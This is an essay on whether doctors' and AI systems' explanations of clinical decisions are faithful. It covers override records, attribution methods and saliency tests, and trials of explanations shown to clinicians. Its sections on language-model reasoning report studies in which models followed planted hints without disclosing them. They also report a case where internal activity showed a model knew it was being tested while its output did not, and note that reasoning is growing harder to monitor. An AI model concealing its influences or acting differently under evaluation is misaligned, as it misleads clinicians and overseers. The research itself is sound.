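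Lack of time could explain much of this. The wards in Riyadh produced more than three alerts for every drug ordered. If doctors in the two hospitals had spent 15 seconds typing an honest reason for each override, the total would have been about 17,600 hours, enough to occupy three or four doctors full time for the whole period. *Alert override as a habitual behavior*, a 2017 article, proposes instead that people who see too many alerts come to dismiss them automatically, with little conscious intention. If so, a doctor who picks a reason from the menu isn't concealing her real one, because she had none before the menu appeared.

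Data on alerts sometimes don't show whether a doctor was busy or was avoiding giving a reason. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied an alert that appeared when a family doctor opened the record of a patient with kidney disease and high blood pressure. Doctors had to give a reason to override it, but not to choose "remind me next visit", which they did 14.6% of the time. The researchers think the doctors may have been too busy to act, or may have chosen this option to avoid giving a reason.

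### What a menu of reasons does to honesty

Two hospital prescribing systems used the same database of drug interactions, but one offered clinicians a menu of reasons for overriding an alert and the other asked them to type their reasons. Over a year and 15,636 alerts, the reasons from the menu matched those from the free-text site only 46% of the time. Clinicians who typed gave many reasons that weren't on the menu, and they often wrote that the alert was inappropriate and explained why. The two sites had different doctors and patients, so this doesn't mean that 54% of the menu choices were false, but it is hard to account for so large a gap unless the menu itself changed the answers. Free-text reasons are harder to count, because clinicians word the same reason differently. They wrote "will monitor as recommended" in 209 ways.

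A menu lets a doctor pick a reason that is close enough instead of having to type her own, and it shows her which reasons the hospital considers acceptable. For example, she might renew a risky drug combination because a senior specialist started it and she doesn't want an argument. She can select "Benefit outweighs risk", and nobody will question it. She has not exactly lied, since she may also believe it, but a colleague reading the record would think she had weighed the risks herself.

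Even doctors who want to answer honestly may not find their reason on the menu. "Will monitor", the most popular category in the American data, was available at only five of the ten sites, so doctors at the other five who planned to monitor had to choose something else. In Riyadh, nearly every item named the person who had approved or reviewed the order and none described the patient, so doctors could not select a medical reason, even if they had an excellent one.

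Having clinicians choose a plain fact from a short menu can work much better. Walk-in clinics in Tennessee began requiring a diagnosis with every antibiotic order. Oertli, Staub and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of mandatory indications for outpatient antibiotic orders*, found that 95.2% of the choices matched the diagnosis in the clinician's notes. The same clinician wrote both, so the match shows consistency but not necessarily candour. The bronchitis option included the words "antibiotics typically not indicated", and the researchers suspect that some clinicians avoided it for that reason. Agreement for bronchitis fell slightly, but chance could easily explain the change.

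Clinicians often give uninformative reasons even when colleagues can read them. In *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions*, Brown, Zelch and colleagues (2022) studied alerts about opioids, drugs that are risky for older patients, and unnecessary tests. Other clinicians could read whatever the doctor typed in response, and if she typed nothing, the record stated that she had given no justification. Doctors still typed nothing in about a third of cases. Their entries averaged 29 characters, and for 65% of them three physicians couldn't tell whether the decision was appropriate. Doctors justified 76% of the opioid orders but only 21% of the tests, perhaps because they expected more scrutiny over opioids.

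Having to write a reason can also change the decision. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change* describes a trial in which this requirement cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing by 7 percentage points, although a smaller pilot had found no effect. Some of those doctors may have decided not to prescribe to avoid putting their reason in writing, while others may have reconsidered whether to prescribe.

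### Lawyers, colleagues and patients

In a 2009 national survey of American physicians, nearly 20% said that in the previous year they had not fully disclosed an error to a patient because they feared a lawsuit, according to I.M. Matters (2012), a publication of the American College of Physicians. Brophy (2012) points out in *In the Literature* that doctors widely agree that honesty with patients is essential, so the true figure may well be higher. However, this is evidence about hiding mistakes from patients, which is different from hiding one's reasoning from a colleague.

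In interviews for *Sonographers' perspectives towards the increase in medico-legal litigation*, many people who perform ultrasound scans described writing ambiguous reports to reduce their legal risk. One said they would otherwise have been more decisive, but "you don't want to put your head on the block". Such a report still contains reasons, but it commits its writer to less. Fear can also make clinicians write too much. *Defensive healthcare practice*, a review of interview studies, lists excessive documentation among the usual examples of defensive behaviour. Many clinicians in those studies agreed that fear of complaints or litigation sometimes affects decisions, but apart from caesarean sections they gave few examples of how it changed treatment. Several also said that defensive and medical motives mix. A doctor who orders an extra scan may not know which motive came first, in which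 case she is partly unable and partly unwilling to explain her decision.

Doctors may also blame lawyers because other motives are harder to admit. *A qualitative interview study of Australian physicians on defensive practice* reports a remark that doctors find it easier to talk about their fear of lawyers than about their fear of looking bad in front of others. If many doctors feel this way, surveys about litigation overstate its importance and miss doctors' wish to protect their authority. A doctor with that wish has reason not to record that she was unsure, or that she copied what the last doctor did. The study is too small to show how common this is, and eight of its 17 interviewees had a professional interest in medical law.

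Clinicians also write differently when patients can read their notes. *Does Patient Access to Clinical Notes Change Documentation?* brings together surveys in which 22% of Swedish mental health clinicians and 67% of Swedish oncologists admitted to writing less candidly. About a quarter of American primary care physicians had changed how they recorded the diseases they were considering. Many of these omissions are meant to spare patients worry. *Impact of Patient Online Record Access on Documentation* describes clinicians who leave out hunches and unconfirmed diagnoses for this reason, though the next clinician might have needed them. The loss to colleagues may be small. At the University of Kansas Hospital, 53% of the clinicians in *Attitudes and Experiences of Clinicians After Mandated Implementation of Open Notes* had changed their notes, but 83% of the senior physicians thought the notes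 were as useful to colleagues as before.

Some clinicians leave facts out of a patient's record because recording them could harm the patient. Emergency staff in Indiana, interviewed for *Impact of Abortion Bans on Emergency Care for Patients With Vaginal Bleeding*, worried that even recording that a pregnancy was unwanted might get the woman into trouble.

Moral judgements of patients are harder to study. In one of the surveys of open notes, around half of the American primary care physicians had dropped terms such as "non-compliant". That spares the patient an insult, but the doctor may still hold the opinion and act on it. The Plymouth doctors who were reluctant to treat smokers said so to an interviewer, but they would be very unlikely to write it where the smoker could read it. Doctors can also avoid mentioning rationing. A doctor who keeps the last intensive care bed for a younger patient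 can write that the older one was unlikely to benefit, which may be true. None of the 177 override reasons allowed a clinician to say that a treatment cost too much or that somebody else needed it more. But warnings about drug interactions seldom raise such questions, so override records can't show how often doctors ration care without saying so.

### Admitting to the use of AI

A doctor who consults a chatbot has a newer reason to keep quiet. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, ran an experiment with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins in August and September 2024. Each read one of three descriptions, assigned at random, of a physician treating a patient with diabetes. In one version the physician used no AI. In another the physician relied on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, as the main aid to the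 decision, and in the last used it only to check a decision. The average ratings were:

| Rating | No AI | AI to check | AI as main aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (out of 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 |
| Overall competence (out of 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 |
| Patient's healthcare experience (out of 5) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 |

The participants rated the technology slightly useful for making assessments accurate (4.30 out of 7) and rated a version customised for their own institution higher (4.96), but they still thought less of a colleague who used it.

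The participants were volunteers from one health system who judged a fictional physician, and opinions may have softened since 2024 as more doctors have used these tools. Yang and colleagues did not measure whether anyone conceals using AI, but they found a motive to conceal it, and a motive to tell a half-truth about how it was used. Using AI "to check" recovered more than half of the lost rating for skill. A doctor who asked the chatbot first and agreed with its answer would therefore look better if she said she had made her own decision first. Anyone who later retraced the decision would then believe that she and the chatbot had agreed independently, when she had already seen its answer.

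### Getting the reasons anyway

Colleagues can often get reasons out of a reluctant doctor. A radiologist's report has to describe what she saw. When she presents a patient at a case conference, colleagues who have looked at the same scan can ask her why she ruled something out. An official inquiry may be able to compel her to answer. Questioning can't uncover an influence she was never aware of, but it works better against reluctance because colleagues can notice when an answer doesn't fit the record.

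Disagreement with an AI can prompt this kind of conversation. Cardiologists surveyed for *Alignment Between Cardiologists and AI-Driven Diagnostic Systems* most often said that if AI contradicted them about heart disease, they would order more tests. Many also said they would ask a colleague for advice or a second opinion, and they would presumably have to explain the case to get it. These were stated intentions, though, and the cardiologists might act differently in a busy clinic.

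Reviewers can sometimes find a possible reason for overruling an AI without asking the clinician. In *Clinical Trial Notifications Triggered by Artificial Intelligence–Detected Cancer Progression*, software emailed oncologists when it predicted that a patient's treatment would soon change. The oncologists disagreed in 44 of their 254 replies. Researchers who read the records attributed 27 of the disagreements to scans that were ambiguous or showed only slow growth, and found no obvious explanation for five. The records therefore show that there were usually grounds for disagreeing, but the oncologists may have had other reasons in mind.

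Clinicians can also be very frank when it carries no risk for them. Aaron, McEvoy and Ray (2019), in *Cranky comments*, looked for irritation in the free-text reasons clinicians gave for overriding alerts. The comments exposed malfunctions in 26% of the active rules in the hospital's system. These clinicians were explaining why the computer was wrong, which is much easier to put in writing than their own doubts.

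Doctors have a reasonable case for keeping some reasons to themselves. Sharing a hunch about cancer can frighten a patient for weeks, and the hunch may turn out to be wrong. A doctor who has to justify every routine decision also has less time for the difficult ones. This discretion is easiest to defend if the doctor would still explain the decision to a colleague who had good reason to ask, which is close to what Holzinger and colleagues want from machines.

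A hospital can press a doctor to share reasons she knows but is withholding, much as a court might order a company to disclose a secret risk score. Neither can get an explanation from a neural network this way. Doctors' unwillingness to explain therefore gives little support to the charge that demanding explanations from AI is a double standard.

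## Can a machine's decision be faithfully reconstructed?

A hospital can't question a neural network about its decision, but engineers can run experiments on it that would be impossible with a doctor. They can rerun the same case, change one finding to see how the output changes, or inspect the network's internal numbers. Whether this gives a faithful reconstruction depends on whether the doctor in the pneumonia case wants to recover the 81% itself, the part each finding played in it, or the reasons in words.

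### Replaying the decision

In 2017 a group of computer scientists at Berkeley called for systems that can "record and faithfully replay" the computations behind a decision. To replay the 81% as Stoica, Song and colleagues (2017), in *A Berkeley View of Systems Challenges for AI*, had in mind, the hospital would need to have stored:

- the X-ray and the other data exactly as the network received them, after any cropping or rescaling
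- the version of the network, with all its weights, and of the software that ran it
- the settings, such as the probability above which the screen displays "pneumonia"
- the random seed, a number that fixes the program's random choices, if it makes any
- for a language model, the whole prompt, including any instructions the vendor added, and every document or note the system looked up

Replaying a decision from the patient's live record is less reliable than replaying it from stored inputs, because the record may have changed since. If a nurse enters the patient's swollen ankles at noon, an afternoon replay of a morning decision will use a finding the system didn't have.

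Even with everything stored, a replay on a different computer may not match the original. Computers round numbers as they go, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds the first two numbers first, and 0.6 if it adds the last two first. A difference this small could normally change a decision only if the network's score was very close to the threshold.

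Language models that a company runs on its own servers are harder to replay. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same question can produce different answers. Turning the randomness off helps, but the company's computers process many customers' requests together. The size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added, which affects rounding and can change the word chosen. One different word early on can then change everything after it. The company may also update or withdraw the model, and the hospital has no copy of the old one. Unless its contract says otherwise, the hospital can keep only a log of inputs and outputs.

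Rerunning a model and getting 81% again doesn't explain the figure. Stoica and colleagues were more interested in replaying a decision with altered inputs, for example by masking parts of a security video to find out what set off a false alarm. Many methods of explaining opaque models are elaborate versions of this.

### Dividing up the 81%

LIME, a method from 2016, explains one prediction by approximating the model's behaviour near one patient. It generates many imaginary patients who differ slightly from the woman with pneumonia and runs the network on each. It then fits a simple model, such as a weighted sum, to the results, counting the patients most like her most heavily. The simple model's weights are the explanation. Holzinger and colleagues, who used LIME in 2017 as their main example of a post-hoc method, describe the simple model as "locally faithful", meaning that it has to match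 the network only near this patient. But someone has to decide how similar a patient must be to count as near, and a second run can give a somewhat different explanation because the imaginary patients are generated at random.

Shapley values come from the mathematics of dividing a team's winnings fairly among its members. They need a baseline, which is a patient to compare this one with. The program starts from the baseline patient, changes the findings to the real patient's one at a time, and notes how far each change moves the output. Since the result can depend on the order of the changes, it averages over every possible order. For finding $i$ out of $n$ findings, this gives

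$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ runs over every set of the other findings, and $v(S)$ is the output when the findings in $S$ have the real patient's values and the rest have the baseline's.

Suppose the pneumonia software used only three findings, each either present (1) or absent (0), and calculated the percentage like this:

$$f = 20 + 30(\text{shadow}) + 10(\text{fever}) - 9(\text{ankles}) + 30(\text{shadow} \times \text{fever})$$

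The last term is an interaction, which adds 30 points only when a patient has both a shadow and a fever. The woman has all three findings, so her figure is 20 + 30 + 10 − 9 + 30 = 81. The first comparison is with a patient who has none of them and whose figure is 20. The shadow adds 30 points if it comes before the fever in the order and 60 if it comes after. Each happens in half of the six orders, so the shadow's Shapley value is 45. Fever adds 40 or 10, averaging 25, and the ankles always subtract 9. The three values add up to 61, the difference between 20 and 81.

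With other baselines, the same software and the same patient give different answers:

| Finding | Compared with a patient who has no findings (20%) | Compared with a patient who has only a fever (30%) | Compared with a patient who has a shadow and swollen ankles but no fever (41%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | +45 | +60 | 0 |
| Fever | +25 | 0 | +40 |
| Swollen ankles | −9 | −9 | 0 |
| Total | +61 | +51 | +40 |

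All of these columns are correct. The last comes closest to the doctor's question of why the software favours infection, because it compares the patient with someone who looks like a typical case of heart failure. It attributes the result entirely to the fever. A doctor who thinks 37.9 °C is hardly a fever would know to doubt the weight given to temperature, whereas the first column would have led her to recheck the X-ray.

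Programs usually average over a sample of past patients instead of using a single baseline, so the explanation can change if the sample comes from the heart ward instead of the emergency department. They also approximate the calculation, because 20 findings can be combined in more than a million ways. Some combinations of the real patient with a baseline patient describe patients who could not exist, and there is little reason to trust the model's output for these.

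### Do heat maps track the network?

The simplest heat maps show how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker. Grad-CAM, probably the best known method, works on a coarser grid near the end of the network and highlights where the patterns that raise the output are strongest. *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* names about ten more methods. Plass, Kargl and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability and causability in digital pathology*, warn that they often produce different maps for the same image, and that doctors who don't specialise in these methods can't be expected to know why.

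In 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo and colleagues, proposed a test that any faithful saliency map should pass. Researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers, which erases everything it learned, and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't have shown what the network had learned. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods Adebayo and colleagues tested fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation among the methods that failed.

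People still cite this result against heat maps in general, but later work has weakened it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. With pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the right answer, guided backpropagation passed too. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) applied the test to two chest X-ray networks, and Grad-CAM passed on both. Randomising the final layer produced maps that had almost no correlation with the originals (0.03 and −0.13). This shows that the maps depend on what the network learned, which is a minimal requirement.

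A test that covers up parts of the image is harder to pass. *Soft-CAM* (2025) divides each image into small squares, covers the ones the map ranks highest, and records how fast the network's confidence falls. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) applied the same idea to vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They covered each of 256 squares of an X-ray in turn and compared the effect on the answer with the model's attention map. For three versions of Google's MedGemma, and for a general model called Qwen3-VL tested on a coarser grid, the squares the map highlighted mattered slightly less than the others, with correlations between −0.05 and −0.17. On a second set of X-rays, the correlations for MedGemma were close to zero.

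A third model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation, but it gave the same answer 99.1% of the time without the image. A heat map can't explain much if the model barely used the X-ray, however sensible the map looks. These were small models, with eight billion weights or fewer, and larger ones may do better. An ordinary X-ray classifier narrowly passed a related test. It scored 0.690 when the researchers revealed an image bit by bit in the order its heat map suggested, and 0.666 when they revealed it in random order.

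When a grey square covers part of a chest X-ray, the network's output may change because of the square itself rather than what it hides, since the square looks like nothing in the network's training images. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, discusses how filling areas with a fixed value can distort such tests. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried other fills, and none made the correlations positive.

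Some tests of explanations measure whether they locate disease rather than whether they are faithful to the model's decision. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans. Only 37 marked the right slice, and none marked the core of the lesion. A map that misses the lesion can still be faithful, because the model may have based its decision on the area the map marks.

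A strange map may not warn the doctor of a mistake. Chapagai and colleagues trained their two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. The researchers measured how far each map was concentrated on the chest and tested whether this separated correct flags from false ones. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the Grad-CAM maps scored 0.48 and 0.52 at the original hospital, while the networks' own confidence scored 0.65 and 0.66.

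One network's maps scored better in Hanoi, at 0.62, but the pattern had reversed. Among flags of similar confidence, maps more concentrated on the chest went with slightly more errors at the original hospital and fewer in Hanoi. As a result, a rule for spotting errors that the researchers had fitted at the original hospital worked worse in Hanoi with the maps than without them. Concentration on the chest is a crude measure, since a map can stay inside the chest and still highlight the wrong lung. LIME did no better overall, and neither did SHAP, a program that estimates Shapley values.

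For one of the networks, there is a mathematical reason not to expect much. Its last step gives each of $N$ places in the image a value $M_j$ for pneumonia and averages them:

$$\text{score} = b + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_j$$

The heat map displays the values $M_j$, so it is entirely faithful to the last step of the calculation. But it only distributes the score across the image and adds no independent evidence about whether the score is right. If the network misclassifies fluid as infection, the map will highlight the fluid just as it would an infection.

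### Reasons written by language models

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which is what doctors are used to. Many newer models write a long working text, called a reasoning trace, before a shorter response for the user. To test whether the trace or the response is faithful, researchers ask a question, then ask it again with an added cue such as "the correct answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the cue influenced it, and a faithful explanation should mention the cue.

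*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (Linzmayer and Elhadad, 2026) reports that when researchers at Anthropic planted hints in 2025, the models' reasoning often disclosed them less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the exercise with 12 models that anyone can download, and found that disclosure depended greatly on the kind of hint. The disclosure rate was 69.9% for hints hidden in technical data attached to the question, 53.9% for hints that appealed to an opinion, and 35.5% for hints about earlier answers. The last two kinds are the worrying ones in a hospital, because a patient's notes are full of other people's opinions and earlier answers.

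Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this on medical questions. Their concern is partly with a familiar problem in hospital records, where one doctor's wrong diagnosis gets copied from note to note until it reads like an established fact. They added either a false clinical claim that supported a wrong answer or a bare statement that the wrong answer was correct. The first two columns of figures come from 8,627 questions and the others from 1,153 of them:

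| Model | Chose the wrong answer after the false claim | Chose it after the bare statement | Response left out the claim | Response left out the statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (14-billion-weight version) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare statement contained no medical information, yet it had more influence than the false evidence and appeared less often in the responses. GPT-5.4 mostly disregarded the statement when it came from the patient, but not when it came from an authority.

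The reasoning traces left out the cue much less often than the responses did, only 2% to 19% of the time. A second AI model, given guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted decisions when it read an open model's traces, and wrongly flagged 5% of the sound ones. When it read only the responses, it caught at most 32%. But the companies that make the leading models withhold the full traces, so a doctor who uses one of these models gets the less informative text.

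A trace that doesn't mention the cue can still carry its influence. Linzmayer and Elhadad cut off 40 such traces from the DeepSeek model at various points, removed the cue from the question, and had the model continue. When the cue was false evidence, the model typically became as likely as not to give the wrong answer once it had about the first third of the trace. When the cue was a bare statement, this took about 72% of the trace. The written steps did lead to the wrong answer, but they didn't show why the model had taken them.

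In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three leading models of 2025 on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. When they added a hint that a wrong answer was correct, the models chose that answer 74% to 85% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus mentioned the hint in 51% of its explanations, while ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never did.

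Afolabi and colleagues also deleted from each question the words that a model had quoted as the basis for a step in its reasoning. The answer changed only about 10% of the time, which they take as a sign that many of the stated steps played no real part. That goes a little too far. If a patient has five signs of pneumonia, a good doctor will make the same diagnosis from four of them, but she can still honestly list all five as her reasons.

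In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), Xu, Gao and colleagues changed the questions instead, for example by turning "acute" into "chronic" or reversing a patient's sex. In 72.9% of these edits, neither the model's reasoning nor its answer reflected the change. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who checked 197 of the edited questions found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them. It is harder to justify reasoning that ignores the edit. For example, when the researchers changed a question about acute mountain sickness to one about chronic mountain sickness, a small Llama model still explained the treatment of the acute kind. Most of the models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, so the 72.9% figure is weak evidence about the best current ones.

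### Testing a doctor's account and a machine's

These results resemble what psychologists found in people. The shoppers who chose the stockings on the right never mentioned position, much as the models seldom mentioned the hints. The Plymouth doctors mostly made the opposite mistake of claiming too many influences. The percentages for doctors and machines come from such different tasks that they can't show whose explanations are more truthful.

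Researchers can, however, test a machine's account far more thoroughly than a doctor's. To learn whether the ankle finding affected a doctor's decision about one patient, they would have to ask her to judge the case again without it, and she would remember her first answer. Judgement analysis avoids this problem but shows only how she weighs findings on average. An engineer with a stored copy of a network can rerun it on the same case with any finding changed, as often as necessary.

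Doctors are least reliable about what would have changed their decision. In the invented software above, the figure would have been 41% if the temperature had been normal. Finding this out doesn't require LIME or a heat map, and the answer is faithful because it comes from the model itself. Plass and colleagues want pathologists to be able to ask such "what-if" questions directly. The method works best on a list of findings. With an X-ray, someone has to paint out the shadow to see how the network's conclusion would change without it, and the result may depend on how well they do it.

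One advantage of doctors' accounts is that a colleague can keep asking questions without special access, whereas outsiders can test a commercial system this way only if the company lets them.

### Models that need no second explanation

This problem hardly arises with a short risk score, because the printed weights are the ones that produced the result. The main doubt is about accuracy. The interpretable model from Caruana and colleagues did almost as well on the pneumonia records of the 1990s as the neural networks had. Holzinger and colleagues write in their 2017 paper that the same kind of model also handled hundreds of thousands of patients and thousands of attributes, with accuracy comparable to the best opaque methods. But they also write that models with clear explanations, such as decision trees, tend to be less accurate. Both statements can be true, since a single tree is much cruder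 than a model like Caruana's, which adds together carefully fitted curves.

These results date from 2015 and concern data in tables, so they don't show how such models compare with the newest systems. A model with thousands of attributes also can't be read the way a short score can. A doctor could still get an exact list of the terms that contributed most to one patient's risk, but nobody would have checked all the curves for mistakes like the one about asthma.

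For images, engineers can sometimes make part of the calculation readable. Plass and colleagues describe software for measuring Ki-67, a protein that marks dividing cells and helps pathologists judge how fast a cancer is growing. The program labels each tumour cell on the slide as stained or unstained and reports the percentage that are stained. If it labels 240 of 800 cells as stained, the result is 30%. A pathologist who thinks 40 of those 240 are actually unstained can correct the labels and get 25%. She doesn't know how the network recognises a stained cell, but she can check every cell and recalculate the percentage. This works because the diagnosis already depends on a count. It would work for the shadow on the chest X-ray only if doctors could agree on which smaller findings should add up to pneumonia.

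### Reading the activity inside

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on approximations or the model's own account by examining what happens inside the network. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into meaningful components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team has shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because people increasingly need interpretability tools to understand and catch misbehaviour by today's models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in December 2025.

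Anthropic made the change partly in response to concern that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this continues, tests like Linzmayer and Elhadad's may reveal less about future models, even where companies disclose the reasoning traces.

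A more promising approach is to translate the internal activity into ordinary language. At any moment, a language model's activity is a long list of numbers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model to turn such a list into a description, and a second copy to turn the description back into numbers. The closer the new numbers are to the originals, the better the pair scores. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, such descriptions revealed cases in which the model's activity indicated that it was being tested, although its written output did not.

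In principle, this could show that a model had relied on an old diagnosis in the notes while its explanation mentioned only the shadow and the fever. But the training rewards descriptions that let the second copy recover the numbers. It doesn't explicitly reward truth, so a description could contain false details and still score well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods.

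Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve and deploy tools that inspect a model's internal activity. These tools require access to the model's internal numbers. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers could try them, but one that sends its questions to a company's servers normally receives only text.

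## Do explanations help clinicians overrule the right decisions?

An explanation can accurately describe how a machine produced its answer and still not help the doctor reading it. She may ignore it, misunderstand it, or be convinced by it when the answer is wrong. To learn how explanations affect decisions, researchers have to show clinicians similar advice, some of it wrong, with and without explanations.

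### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A clinician uses a machine well if she follows its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and the machine is right in a share $a$ of cases. If she follows a share $F$ of its right advice and rejects a share $R$ of its wrong advice, then

$$\text{her accuracy} = aF + (1-a)R$$

Many studies report only her accuracy, which can improve even while she catches fewer of the machine's errors. These invented figures show how:

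| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice she follows ($F$) | 95% | 98% |
| Wrong advice she rejects ($R$) | 40% | 25% |
| Her accuracy if the machine is right 90% of the time | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Her accuracy if the machine is right 60% of the time | 73.0% | 68.8% |

The explanations make this clinician slightly more willing to follow right advice and much less willing to reject wrong advice. If the machine is right about 90% of patients, she makes more right decisions with the explanations than without them, because she sees nine pieces of right advice for every wrong one. If its accuracy falls below about 83%, perhaps because another hospital uses a different scanner, the same explanations make her decisions worse overall. Researchers running a trial at the first hospital would miss this unless they counted the cases with wrong advice separately.

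Trust ratings are even less informative, because a doctor who says that explanations increased her trust may be following more right advice, more wrong advice, or more of both. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gave clinicians only correct advice, so it could measure $F$ but not $R$, and anything that made the clinicians more compliant would have looked like an improvement.

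Even the two rates need careful interpretation. A doctor who has already diagnosed pneumonia counts as following a machine that agrees with her, although it may not have influenced her. Some researchers therefore ask for the doctor's judgement before showing the advice, then count how often the advice changes it. And when there are many possible diagnoses, a doctor can reject a wrong answer but choose another wrong one.

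### Heat maps

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the usual benchmark, tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from being misled by a biased AI model. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. They read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. The doctor in the pneumonia case faces a similar choice.

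The clinicians judged two patients without help and six with an AI's predictions. The remaining patient came with advice from an imaginary colleague. Jabbour and colleagues made the predictions systematically biased for three patients. Half of the clinicians, 226 of them, also saw heat maps, which ought to have given the bias away. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of maps that highlighted low bone density in patients over 80, which is no evidence of lung disease. Without help, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The predictions changed that by the following numbers of percentage points:

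| | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions did far more harm than the standard ones did good. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that the patients didn't have. Healthcare Dive reports that the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss, a difference that was not statistically significant. (The table gives a slightly different figure, presumably because of rounding.) The maps may have helped a little, but even a real gain of 2.3 points would be only a fifth of the loss.

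Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice the model was behaving incorrectly, since the maps highlighted only irrelevant areas. The experiment can't show whether they overlooked the maps, misread them, or saw the problem and followed the prediction anyway. It was also a web survey in which no patient could be harmed, and radiologists might have found the maps more useful than clinicians who mainly decide on treatment.

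Another possible reason for such a result is that the heat maps don't reflect what the network used. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues took unusual care to rule this out by comparing 16 ways of making the maps and choosing the one most faithful to their network. They then recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, to read 25 brain scans each. The surgeons had to decide whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of a common type of brain tumour, or a lower grade.

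For each scan, a surgeon gave an answer, then could change it after seeing the network's answer and again after seeing the heat map. Average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% after the surgeons saw the network's answer, and to 88.5% after they saw the map. Chance could easily explain the second increase. The network alone scored 88.0% on these scans. The surgeons had become about as accurate as the network, mostly by adopting its answers, and the maps did not make the surgeons and network together more accurate than the network alone.

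A review of imaging studies by Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, also reports that 31% of the changes the maps prompted were wrong. With only two possible grades, the other 69% must have been right. Surgeons probably rarely changed their answers at this stage, since accuracy rose only slightly.

The surgeons also rated how well each map agreed with their own judgement, from 0 to 10. Of two maps for correct answers, one averaged 7.3 and the other 3.1. A map for a wrong answer averaged 4.1, so anyone who trusted the network more when its map looked sensible would have trusted that answer more than one of the right ones. Another map, for an answer that contradicted the official diagnosis, averaged 6.7, although Jin and colleagues raise a doubt about that diagnosis. They think the maps failed because they marked areas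 of the scan with no description of the clinical features there and no reasons. The network was wrong about only three of the 25 scans, too few to measure $R$ precisely.

Ud Din and colleagues describe two more tests with similar results. In one, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and neither heat maps nor heat maps with numerical details reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so an unfaithful explanation method can't account for the result. In the other, 45 emergency physicians saw heat maps with an AI's readings of chest X-rays for COVID-19 during their ordinary work. Although the AI was accurate, the physicians didn't change their diagnoses, so it couldn't correct any mistakes they made.

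Rudin would presumably answer that all these maps were post-hoc explanations and that an interpretable model might do better. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) describes one of the few direct comparisons. Clinicians decided how urgently patients should see a glaucoma specialist, using no AI, an AI that gave no explanation, an AI with post-hoc explanations, or an interpretable model. Those who used the interpretable model overstated the urgency less often than those who had no AI, but understated it about as often. They also found the interpretable model more helpful than the AI that gave no explanation.

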